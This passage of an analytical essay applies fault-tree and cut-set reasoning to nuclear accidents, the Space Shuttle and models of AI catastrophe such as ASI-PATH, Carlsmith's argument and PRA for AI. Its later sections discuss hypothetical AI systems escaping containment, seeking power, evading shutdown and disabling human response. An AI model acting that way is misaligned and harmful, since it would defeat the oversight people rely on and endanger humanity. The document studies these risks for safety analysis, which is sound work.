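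The study's estimates also depended heavily on guesses about whether operators could have repaired or worked around a failure. Basin and colleagues compared the study's figures with those of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. For Browns Ferry, Minarick and Kukielka put the probability of severe core damage at 0.39, while the institute put it below 0.0036. The two groups used similar event trees, but Minarick and Kukielka treated the loss of high-pressure cooling as certain, while the institute gave it a probability of 0.05 and was also more optimistic about the other ways of cooling the core. The institute's estimates were lower for every precursor it reassessed except one. Its ties to the industry may help explain this, but its engineers may also have known more about what operators could do.

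Errors in the probabilities of individual events could fully explain why WASH-1400's total was too low, even if its trees missed no combinations. Minarick and Kukielka found that many of these probabilities agreed with the plants' records to within a factor of ten. But if two events in a cut set are each ten times as likely as the model assumes, the set is a hundred times as likely.

Risk does seem to have fallen after 1979. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, gives 2.3 × 10⁻³ for 1969–1979 and 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for 1980–1981, using the same selection criteria for both periods. Without Three Mile Island, the first figure would be roughly half as large, but still about seven times the second. Sattison attributes the improvement to more reliable systems, extra protection and weaker links between failures.

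### Fukushima

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake that struck Japan in March 2011 cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, but the plant's emergency power supply worked at first. The tsunami that followed disabled the emergency supply too, and the cores of three reactors melted.

Engineers call the loss of both supplies a station blackout, and they had known about it for decades. WASH-1400 identified it as an important route to a meltdown, and the NRC issued a rule on it in 1988. But WASH-1400 concentrated on accidents that began inside the plant, where the two supplies might well fail for separate reasons. An earthquake and the tsunami it causes can disable both, so blackouts can be far more frequent than if the supplies failed independently.

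By 2011 analysts knew how to include such hazards, and in 1990 the NRC had studied accidents that earthquakes and floods could cause at US plants. Adding tsunamis to the tree accounts for the missed dependence, but analysts then have the hard task of estimating how often a wave larger than any in the plant's records would occur.

The neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant came close to a complete combination of failures. The same earthquake and tsunami flooded much of the plant, but one of its four outside power lines survived (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018, *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*). The operators kept control and prevented core damage.

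Wheatley and colleagues also compare risk assessments with the worldwide record. They count five reactors with core damage in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is a rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a plausible range from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. The three Fukushima reactors did not fail independently, so a more cautious test counts them as one accident and measures how surprising a total of three accidents would be.

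| Assumed core-damage frequency per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 15,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.15 | 0.05% |
| 0.00005 (WASH-1400's meltdown figure) | 0.75 | 4% |
| 0.0001 | 1.5 | 19% |

The record makes a long-run average of 10⁻⁵ very hard to believe, but it is compatible with 10⁻⁴, the usual upper limit for older plants. It does not rule out 10⁻⁵ for the best plants today, because most of the recorded reactor-years came from less safe plants or from earlier versions of the same ones.

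### The Space Shuttle

The first estimates for the Space Shuttle were much less accurate. After the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman examined NASA's safety figures and, according to Big Think, found that managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight.

Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts recalculated the risk by applying their current model, which drew on 30 years of flights, to the Shuttle as it had been at earlier stages. *Shuttle Risk Progression* gives their estimate for the early flights as about 1 in 10, which is 10,000 times the managers' figure. A news report reproduced by collectSPACE, a spaceflight website, says the Shuttle had become ten times safer since its first flight in 1981. The programme's manager, John Shannon, said NASA had no way of knowing the real risk at the time.

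The new figure may be somewhat too high. If each early flight had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, the chance that all 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last would return safely would have been only 8%. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. But the managers' figure is not defensible, since it implies that the chance of losing even one shuttle in that many flights was about 1 in 740.

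Shannon's remark is too generous to the managers, who could not have known the exact risk but had no good reason to think it was as low as 1 in 100,000. Their figure did not come from a full list of cut sets, because NASA made little use of numerical risk analysis before 1986. A fault tree might have helped with *Challenger*, where the immediate problem was a shared cause. Each joint in the booster rockets had two rubber seals so that the second could hold if the first failed, but cold weather stiffened both.

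### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these cases raise a general problem with very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, their figure is the probability given that their argument is sound. The theory could be wrong, the model could leave something out, or the calculation could contain a mistake.

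If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. When that probability is tiny, almost all the risk can come from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

Around 1970, General Electric calculated that its reactors' emergency shutdown system would fail with a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about 1 in 400 trillion. The regulator's staff thought 1 in 1,000 was more realistic, and Stephen Hanauer, the official who later recruited Rasmussen, called General Electric's estimate "nonsense". As Wellock describes, a manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. A shared cause like this can make redundant parts fail together.

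Suppose we trust General Electric far more than Hanauer did, and give its argument a 99% chance of being sound. If it is not sound, we use the regulator's figure of 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001.

The result is 1 in 100,000, about four billion times General Electric's figure. It would still be 1 in 100,000 if General Electric had calculated a probability a thousand times higher or lower.

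The correction is much smaller when the calculated risk is not so low. Under the same assumptions, a 1% chance that WASH-1400's argument is unsound raises its estimate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Given what the study left out, 1% is probably too low. A 10% chance would raise the estimate to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, roughly three times the original.

Ord and colleagues tested their argument on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophic risks. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a probability that low by itself.

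The calculated probability of a high-order cut set can easily be far smaller than the chance that the analyst has overlooked a shared cause. Multiplying ten failure probabilities of 0.01, for example, gives 10⁻²⁰. A product this small mostly reflects the tree's assumption that the ten events are independent.

The formula does not supply P(X | not A). A flaw in a safety argument removes one reason for thinking disaster unlikely, but there may be others. For the shutdown system, engineers could make a reasonable guess because they had experience with similar equipment. For an event that has never happened, two people could agree that an argument has a 1% chance of being flawed and still disagree by many orders of magnitude about the risk. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how little reassurance a tiny risk estimate provides than for producing a better estimate.

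### Can a list of accidents be complete?

Some people who work on nuclear risk think the lists are better than this history suggests. One is Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis panel and later ran the NRC's research office. Bartel reports that Budnitz, looking back after 40 years, said WASH-1400 had captured every important accident sequence and that its frequencies were more or less right. He attributed its errors to a lack of data and experiments.

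Whether Budnitz is right depends on how broadly we describe an accident sequence. WASH-1400 included a small leak followed by a loss of cooling, which describes Three Mile Island broadly, but it did not include the more specific sequence in which a valve sticks open, the panel shows it closed, and the operators turn off the pumps. The broad description may be enough for a designer to see that small leaks deserve more attention. But the probability of a cut set depends on its basic events and the links between them, so a missing detail can make the estimate badly wrong.

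Wheatley and colleagues, one of whom works at the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, are more cautious. They say that nobody can prove a model includes every accident sequence. Leibstadt's own model has 21,730 basic events, and its starting points for accidents include 66 kinds of internal fire, 26 earthquakes and a solar storm. The people who build such models have plainly learned from Browns Ferry. Yet the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the significant precursors at US plants between 2000 and 2010.

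They recommend relying on risk assessments mainly to compare designs and find weak points, and checking the totals against precursors. When they checked US plants this way, they found that the estimated frequency of core damage had fallen about a hundredfold since Three Mile Island. It is now below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, which broadly agrees with the plants' own risk assessments.

That agreement is encouraging, but the two methods are not fully independent, because analysts use risk models to decide how close each precursor came to disaster. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes the precursor analysis is complete and may not fully capture rare accidents beyond what a plant was designed to survive. Neither method will find a combination that is missing from the models and has never produced a near miss.

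## How the choice of basic events changes cut-set order in AI models

No catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence (ASI) has happened, so analysts can't compare their models of one with real events, as reactor analysts can with accidents and near misses. A fault tree for an ASI catastrophe therefore depends much more on the analyst's judgment, including about what to count as one event. That choice can change the order of a minimal cut set without changing the risk.

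### The six conditions in ASI-PATH

ASI-PATH, the fault tree that Barrett and Baum published in 2016, describes a catastrophe that starts with a seed AI, meaning a system that can improve its own hardware or software and so produce ever more intelligent successors. Barrett and Baum call this climb to superintelligence a takeoff. The top event needs six conditions:

1. A takeoff to superintelligence is possible.
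2. Somebody creates a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, and the ASI gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely.

Conditions 1 to 3 put the ASI in control, and conditions 4 to 6 lead it to use that control to cause a catastrophe. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) confirm that all the gates at this level are AND gates, and they multiply the six probabilities to get the risk. This level therefore has one minimal cut set, of order six. But the count changes once we follow the branches beneath conditions 2, 3 and 4 down to basic events.

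### Following the branches down

The seed AI branch offers seven routes. Six of them need only one event each:

- a network of AIs becomes generally intelligent
- developers build an AGI in some other way
- they build a specialist that is good at AI research but worse than people at most things
- they build an AI based partly on the human brain
- they find another novel design
- they create some other kind of seed AI

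The seventh route is to emulate a whole human brain, which requires three events. Someone has to scan a brain in enough detail, translate the scan into a digital model, and run the model.

Containment is harder to count because Barrett and Baum describe its gate in two ways. They write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail or if the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, which is an OR gate. In the next sentence, they restate this as a seed AI taking off and nobody containing the result, which is an AND gate. Both sentences remain in the 2017 journal version.

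An AND gate better fits their definition of containment, which is any measure that stops an ASI from gaining a decisive advantage. A limit that prevents the takeoff does this by itself. With an OR gate, containment would count as having failed even if the developers had safely confined the superintelligence after takeoff. The takeoff can happen in six ways, because it can be fast or slow and come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. Containment of the superintelligence can fail in two ways: the developers use none, or the ASI escapes. An AND gate therefore gives 12 minimal cut sets of order two, and an OR gate gives eight of order one.

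The branch for human attempts to make the AI's goals safe covers three approaches: mathematical proof before launch, training during takeoff, and anything else. Each approach can fail because nobody attempts it, its theory is mistaken, its implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each of these five failures can happen before or during takeoff, so each approach has ten basic events.

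The written description does not state which gate joins the three approaches, but AND makes more sense. With an OR gate, developers who had trained an AI to have safe goals would still count as having failed if they had never attempted a proof. With an AND gate, a minimal cut set contains one failure from each approach, which gives 1,000 combinations of three failures.

We can now write out two complete minimal cut sets, using AND for both of the uncertain gates.

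| Condition | Set with an AI research specialist | Set with a brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff is possible | It is possible | It is possible |
| Seed AI | Developers build the specialist | They scan a brain; they translate the scan; they run the simulation |
| Containment | Better software causes a fast takeoff; nobody has set up containment for a superintelligence | More hardware causes a slow takeoff; the ASI escapes its containment |
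| Human attempts at safe goals | Before takeoff, nobody attempts a proof; nobody attempts training; nobody attempts anything else | A proof uses a mistaken theory; a coding error spoils the training; nobody attempts anything else |
| AI's own attempts | It does not make its goals safe | It does not make its goals safe |
| Deterrence | Nothing deters it | Nothing deters it |
| Order | 9 | 11 |

On this reading, ASI-PATH has 84,000 minimal cut sets, of which 72,000 have order nine and 12,000 have order eleven. If both uncertain gates were OR gates, it would have only 1,680, of orders six and eight.

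Even nine may be too many for the specialist. Barrett and Baum point out that people can train an AI during takeoff only if the takeoff is slow, so a fast takeoff is enough to rule out that training. If an analyst entered the fast takeoff under both branches, like the shared power supply in the plant with two cooling lines, the set would have order eight.

### Gates marked "AND/OR?"

Barrett and Baum also draw the goal-safety branch in terms of specific safety measures. Developers can build four kinds of measure into the seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to training, and anything else that helps. They can also take measures during takeoff. Two gates connect the failures of these measures, and Barrett and Baum label both "AND/OR?" because they do not know which type of gate is right.

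They are unsure how the measures work together. With an AND gate, goal safety fails only if every measure fails, so one good measure is enough. For example, an AI that is open to training may not need safe goals at the start, because people can correct them later. With an OR gate, every measure has to work. Safe initial goals, for instance, may be useless if they change during takeoff.

The gates can be combined in four ways. The last column of this table assumes, for illustration, that each of the five measures fails independently with probability 0.5.

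| Gate joining built-in measures to takeoff measures | Gate joining the four built-in measures | Minimal cut sets | Probability that goal safety fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | One of order five | 3% |
| AND | OR | Four of order two | 47% |
| OR | AND | One of order one and one of order four | 53% |
| OR | OR | Five of order one | 97% |

Barrett and Baum suggest giving each combination of AND and OR gates a probability. If all four combinations are equally likely, the overall chance of failure is 50%, but the chance varies widely between combinations. Halving every measure's failure probability would reduce the overall chance of failure to 0.1% if both gates are AND, but only to 76% if both are OR. Research into whether the measures can replace one another could therefore be more useful than a better estimate of any one measure's failure probability.

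### The same risk with a different order

Unlike changing a gate, splitting a basic event into several steps can change the order of a cut set without changing the risk. Suppose there is a 6% chance that somebody creates a whole brain emulation. As one basic event, this adds one to the order of a cut set. An analyst could instead split it into scanning, with probability 0.5, translation, with probability 0.4 if the scan succeeds, and simulation, with probability 0.3 if the translation succeeds. The emulation then adds three to the order, but its probability is still 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06.

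This works because the second and third figures are conditional probabilities. Without the condition, the chance of a translation is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the chance of a simulation is 0.06. An analyst who treated the steps as independent and multiplied 0.5 by 0.2 by 0.06 would get 0.006, which is ten times too low. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, avoid this mistake by estimating each step given the ones before it. In their simplified example,

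P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Splitting an event into alternatives, by contrast, adds cut sets but doesn't change their order. For example, "somebody creates a seed AI" could be split into six kinds of seed AI, any one of which is enough.

Treating a condition as already met lowers the order. Baum and colleagues did this when they used ASI-PATH to compare the views of Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, two prominent writers on superintelligence. For convenience, they set the probabilities of conditions 1, 2 and 6 to 1, so that only conditions 3, 4 and 5 affected the result:

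| | Containment fails | Human attempts at safe goals fail | AI does not make its goals safe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's arguments | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Goertzel's arguments | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

Baum and colleagues chose these numbers themselves to illustrate the two men's arguments. Weighting the arguments by how convincing they found them gave a risk of about 0.25. They think this is probably too high, because nobody is certain to create a seed AI. The figure is better understood as the risk given that somebody has created one. An order of three is reasonable for that conditional risk, but it would be misleading to compare it with the full model's order of six and conclude that the danger had grown.

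Merging events also lowers the order and can hide how many safeguards there are. In a simpler tree for much the same catastrophe, Barrett and Baum use five conditions: an ASI is possible, somebody builds it, it gains a decisive advantage, its goals are unsafe, and nothing deters it. They merge the human and AI failures to make the goals safe into one event. An even simpler model might have only two events, "somebody builds a dangerous AI" and "safety fails".

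Suppose "safety fails" has a probability of 0.01. That could describe a developer with one safeguard that fails 1% of the time, or a developer with four independent safeguards that each fail about 32% of the time. The two developers are identical in the two-event model, but if somebody switches off one safeguard, the first has no protection left, while the second still has three safeguards, which all fail together about 3% of the time.

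### Carlsmith's argument as a cut set

Philosophical arguments about AI can also look like cut sets. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, presents an argument with six premises, which in simplified form are:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
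3. Building aligned systems will be much harder than building misaligned ones that people still want to use.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power in harmful ways.
5. Some of this power-seeking will permanently disempower humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

If we treat each of the argument's six premises as a basic event, together they form one cut set of order six, so preventing any one of them blocks this route to catastrophe. As with frequent component failures, a high order is little reassurance if the events are likely. If each premise has a probability of 0.6 given the earlier ones, the probability that all six hold is about 0.047, or 1 in 21.

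Taken literally, however, the six premises reduce to the minimal cut set {5, 6}, which has order two. Premise 5 already includes premises 1 and 4, because power-seeking AI can't have disempowered humanity unless somebody was able to build it and it sought power. Premises 2 and 3 help explain how the disaster could come about, but the outcome would be the same without them. To keep an order of six, we have to redefine each event as the next step in a chain, so that premise 5, for example, becomes "once AI systems seek power, they gain enough of it to disempower humanity".

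Premise 6 is a judgment about how bad the outcome would be, not an event that a safety measure could prevent. The argument also covers only one kind of danger. Carlsmith notes that there are many other reasons to worry about AI, so blocking this cut set would not prevent every AI catastrophe. He also describes his probabilities as subjective and his claims as imprecisely defined.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists an AI system's awareness of its own situation as a separate claim, while Carlsmith includes a similar property in premise 1, along with capability and planning. Listing these three properties separately would raise the cut set's order from six to eight without making the catastrophe less likely.

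A hidden assumption that only gives a reason to believe an existing premise does not add another event to the cut set. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) claims that the argument depends on a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, which is roughly the idea that seeking power would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. He finds that the leading defences of the thesis do not establish a version that strong. The thesis is a reason to believe premise 4, which is already in the set, so if Thorstad is right, premise 4 becomes less probable and the order stays the same.

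### How much detail is useful

Baum and colleagues argued in 2017 that models of ASI risk were still simple enough to benefit from more detail, but accepted that a model could eventually become too detailed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants doubted that the available data justified more complex models. Jackson and colleagues warn that a detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy when its results depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions.

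This is difficult partly because the number of possible links between events grows much faster than the number of events. Jackson and colleagues note that five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45. The six main conditions of ASI-PATH form 15 pairs, but its 50 or so basic events form more than 1,200. Most current models of AI risk treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at making that malware hard to detect.

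Baum and colleagues wanted detail partly because it can show where experts disagree, even when nobody can estimate the probabilities well. A six-part model helped them trace the disagreement between Bostrom and Goertzel to specific claims about AI. The objection from the workshop is stronger when an analyst wants a numerical estimate.

The experts at the workshop did not agree on the best kind of model either. The candidates include fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks (diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on other events). Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing the results. The same safety measure may help most in two models even if their totals are very different.

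The "AND/OR?" gates provide an example. If every failure probability is 0.5, the takeoff measures have a Birnbaum importance of 0.94 when the gates differ, compared with 0.06 for each built-in measure. When the gates are the same, all five measures have an importance of 0.06. The chance of failure ranges from 3% to 97% depending on the gates, but improving the takeoff measures always helps at least as much as making the same improvement to one built-in measure. This ranking still depends partly on the choice of events, because the tree splits the built-in measures into four events and counts everything done during takeoff as one.

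Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth. Assessors using their method, PRA for AI, examine a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could harm. They trace, step by step, how each of these could lead to harm and place the resulting scenario in one of nine likelihood bands. The most likely band runs from even odds to 1 in 10, and the least likely covers anything less likely than 1 in a trillion. The wide bands avoid false precision, and the team would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

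Even with wide bands, the reported risk depends on how assessors describe the scenarios. When they produce several scenarios for the same group of characteristics, the reported risk is the highest level among them. Suppose an assessor splits a scenario with a probability of 0.2 into ten narrower ones that cannot happen together, each with a probability of 0.02. The total probability is unchanged, but every scenario now falls into a lower likelihood band, so the reported risk may fall too. The method also produces a table of every scenario by likelihood and severity, which would help a careful reader notice the split.

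### Testing a choice of events

An analyst can test a proposed basic event by asking whether someone could prevent it without having to prevent the others, who could do so, and what evidence would change its probability. Some of the six main conditions of ASI-PATH meet this test better than others.

| Condition | Who could prevent it? | What evidence could bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff is possible | Nobody, because it is a fact about technology | How much AI systems can improve AI |
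| Somebody creates a seed AI | Developers, funders and governments | Knowledge of current projects, except secret ones |
| Containment fails | Developers, and perhaps other AIs | Tests of whether weaker systems can escape |
| Human attempts at safe goals fail | Developers and safety researchers | Tests of weaker systems' goals |
| AI does not make its goals safe | Nobody directly | Weak evidence from how existing systems' goals change |
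| Nothing deters the ASI | Perhaps other powerful AIs | Very little |

People have a clear way to intervene in only three of the six events. The others belong in the model because they affect the probability, but counting them as safeguards would be wrong. An analyst could avoid confusion by reporting both the order of a cut set and how many of its events somebody could prevent.

Splitting a basic event is useful when different people would have to do different things to prevent its parts. Barrett and Baum suggest that boards reviewing the risks of AI research might stop a project to build a brain-like AI, which could need a large dedicated laboratory, more easily than they could stop an AI that emerges from the internet. It therefore makes sense to list these events separately. Splitting "developers install no containment" into failures on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday would add events without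 giving anyone a new way to act.

Some events that look separate are hard to prevent separately, because a measure against one can make another more likely. Baum and colleagues point out that strong confinement makes an AI less likely to escape, but may also limit its contact with people and so make it harder for the AI to learn human values. Goertzel's figures are 0.5 for containment failure and 0.4 for the failure of human attempts to give the AI safe goals, and their product is 0.20. If confinement reduced the first to 0.3 but raised the second to 0.7, the product would be 0.21, so confinement would slightly increase the risk. The analyst can keep both events but has to estimate their probabilities together for each strength of confinement.

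### Failure modes that nobody can list

These tests apply only to events that someone has thought of. ASI-PATH covers the rest with catch-all events such as "other seed AI" and "other failure". These events make the tree formally complete, but no one can look for evidence about an unspecified event or plan to prevent it. Their contribution to the order is also arbitrary, since "other seed AI" counts as one event even if the unknown route would take a dozen steps.

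Engineers can divide a reactor into pumps, valves and cables with known functions, although reactor models still have gaps, as Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island showed. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that modern AI systems do not divide into such parts and can develop new ways to fail while in use. They compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic as it runs. They also argue that a rocket failure has limited consequences, but an advanced AI could change the conditions around it and cause harm without a clear limit.

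Jackson and colleagues say that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on AI risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. The result is a lower bound only if analysts have not overestimated the risk from the scenarios they included. A lower bound can help a developer choose between two safety measures, but it cannot establish that the total risk is low enough to release a system.

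## Whether a single event could cause an AI catastrophe

Any catastrophe has an order of one if the analyst describes it as one event, such as "a superintelligence takes over the world". So that the answer doesn't depend on the wording, we can ask whether there is one event after which catastrophe is more likely than not, even if every other safety layer works as designed. A safety layer is any measure meant to stop a catastrophe when other measures have failed, such as a monitoring system, an off switch or a treaty.

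An AI takeover doesn't count as a single event that causes a catastrophe, because it already includes the failure of whatever should have prevented it. An event can also be necessary for a catastrophe without being enough to cause one. For example, a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence (ASI) can't happen unless somebody builds an ASI, but building one does no harm if its goals are safe.

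A single event could cause a catastrophe while every safety layer works as designed, if it creates a danger that none of them can handle. A containment system designed for today's AI might work perfectly and still fail to hold a superintelligence, just as a high enough wave can pass over an intact sea wall.

### One misaligned system

The best-known candidate for a single cause of AI catastrophe is one superintelligent system with the wrong goals. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the modern discussion to Eliezer Yudkowsky's early writing and to Nick Bostrom, who developed it systematically. Yudkowsky has long argued that people would get only one try at aligning such a system.

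Bostrom's case rests partly on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system at any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, so a superintelligence need not be benevolent. It also rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis about power-seeking that Thorstad questions. In Bostrom's thought experiment, an ASI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible gets rid of people because they might switch it off and because their atoms could become paper clips.

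Both theses concern what the system would try to do, not whether it would succeed. Bostrom warned in 2002, in a passage Kasirzadeh quotes, that a mistake in the system's goals would lead to annihilation "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". To gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, the system has to avoid being shut down first, stay ahead of rival AIs, and find a way to act in the physical world.

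Whether these are separate events depends on how large the AI's lead is. If the lead is small, monitoring, an off switch and rival systems each have some chance of stopping the AI, so the minimal cut set has to include the failure of each. If the lead is large enough, the AI defeats all of them, much as the failure of a shared power supply stops both cooling lines. The argument for a single event therefore depends on whether one system could get that far ahead before anyone reacted.

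An AI catastrophe might not require a single decisive event. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a future in which millions of AIs of roughly human ability run much of the economy and many weapons systems, and come into conflict with people. No single system would have a decisive advantage. They also mention that several misaligned AIs might instead hold each other in check, and humanity would survive.

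### One developer or state

Another candidate is one reckless developer or government. Cappelen and colleagues argue that AI development is a race that no single participant can stop. The winner keeps the rewards, everyone shares the danger, and if one developer drops out, its rivals carry on. A ban on dangerous research therefore requires everyone who could do the research to agree. Suppose ten countries could do it and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping to the ban. The chance that all ten comply is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

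This makes each country a single point of failure for the ban, but not for humanity. A country that breaks the ban also needs the means to build the system. Cappelen and colleagues note that the specialised chips are scarce and extremely hard to manufacture, so controls on them could stop that country. Even if it builds the system, a catastrophe still requires that the system be misaligned or misused and that attempts to stop it fail.

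*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which AI leads to the death of nearly everyone according to who intends the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, an AI, or nobody. The paper points out that humanity has to prevent all five to survive. In a fault tree, the five routes would therefore meet at an OR gate. But each route may still require many events. For example, a state that wants to kill everyone also needs the means to do it.

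An AI catastrophe may not have a single culprit. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of risks to society from AI, includes a type of risk in which no single institution is mainly responsible for creating the harmful technology.

### One discovery

Bostrom also proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some technology capable of ending humanity is cheap and easy to make and use. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin" and suggests including any that would kill more than 90% of people. Nobody knows of one yet, but his candidates include an engineered virus and "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones and which the immune system might not recognise.

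Nielsen thinks superintelligence could find such recipes much sooner than people alone would. Aligning one system would not remove the danger, because someone else could build or modify another to answer dangerous requests. He cites an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

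After the discovery, several more things have to happen. Somebody willing to use the recipe has to obtain it, along with the materials and skill to carry it out, and the defences against it have to fail. Nielsen's own examples show how much these conditions have mattered:

- The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about the apocalypse, and police found enough sarin in its possession to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens.
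- The American weapons designer Ted Taylor believed there was a very simple way to build a nuclear bomb. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built a home-made one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get.
- Scientists working towards mirror life recognised the danger, published a warning and abandoned the work.

These conditions protect us less as access spreads. Suppose a million people have the recipe, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them uses it is 63% in the first year and over 99% within five years. The cut set still includes the event that somebody uses the recipe, but that event is close to certain.

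The remaining protection comes from controlling materials and responding to an attack. Nielsen accepts that institutions have dealt with thousands of new technologies by fixing problems as they arose, but doubts that they could keep up if AI suddenly made dangerous discoveries. A discovery would be enough by itself to cause a catastrophe only if the recipe needed nothing that anyone could control and worked faster than anyone could respond. The hypothesis already assumes much of this by including the words "cheap and easy".

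### Catastrophe as accumulated damage

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms from AI could gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The harms include misinformation, biased decisions, loss of privacy, malicious use, and political and economic instability. She contrasts this with "decisive" scenarios, in which one abrupt event ends or permanently cripples humanity, and compares it to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total does serious damage.

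The final shock can look like a single point of failure, although a healthy society would have survived it. Suppose there are ten kinds of disruption, and any six of them leave society too weak to withstand a severe shock. There are 210 ways to choose six from ten, so the model has 210 minimal cut sets, each of order seven because it contains six disruptions and the shock. An analyst who began after the sixth disruption would find that only the shock was still needed to cause a catastrophe, and might record it as a cut set of order one.

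A fault tree is a crude way to represent accumulative risk, because society can weaken gradually and can recover from one disruption before the next. The accumulative hypothesis is also hard to test. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so nobody can yet say how many disruptions would cause a catastrophe. She doesn't reject the decisive scenarios, and argues that AI governance should address both kinds of risk.

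The contrast between decisive and accumulative catastrophes is mainly about speed, which is different from order, the number of events in a cut set. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". A sudden disaster can still need many earlier failures. Part of the core at Three Mile Island melted within hours, but only after several things had gone wrong. Slow damage can also have a single cause, such as the lead in petrol.

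### Prevention, response and resilience

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divide the defences against human extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows enough people to survive a global catastrophe and recover. All three have to fail, so at this level there is one minimal cut set of order three:

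P(extinction) = P(it starts) × P(it becomes global, if it starts) × P(extinction, if it becomes global).

Halving any of these probabilities halves the risk, so even a society that concentrates on prevention can gain a lot from better response and resilience.

The model suits an engineered virus because companies can screen orders for dangerous genes, governments can use quarantines and vaccines, and isolated communities may escape infection. A hostile superintelligence, unlike a virus, could search for the people it had missed and disable whoever was organising the response. The model's second and third probabilities might then both be close to 1, which would leave prevention as the only real protection.

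The choice of top event also matters here. If the top event is the death of hundreds of millions of people, resilience comes too late to prevent it, so only the other two layers count.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues start from survival. In their view, humanity has four main ways to avoid destruction by AI:

- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too hard, and nobody can build extremely powerful AI.
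- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some powerful systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Any one of the four stories is enough to prevent catastrophe, so each is a minimal path set with one member. Catastrophe requires all four to fail, so the only minimal cut set contains all four failures and has order four. Splitting a story into the conditions it needs adds cut sets without raising the order. For example, a ban needs decision-makers to recognise the danger, judge that it outweighs the benefits, and coordinate with each other. Oversight needs people to detect a dangerous system and disable it. The ban can then fail in three ways and oversight in two, which gives six minimal cut sets of order four if the other two stories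 are kept as single events.

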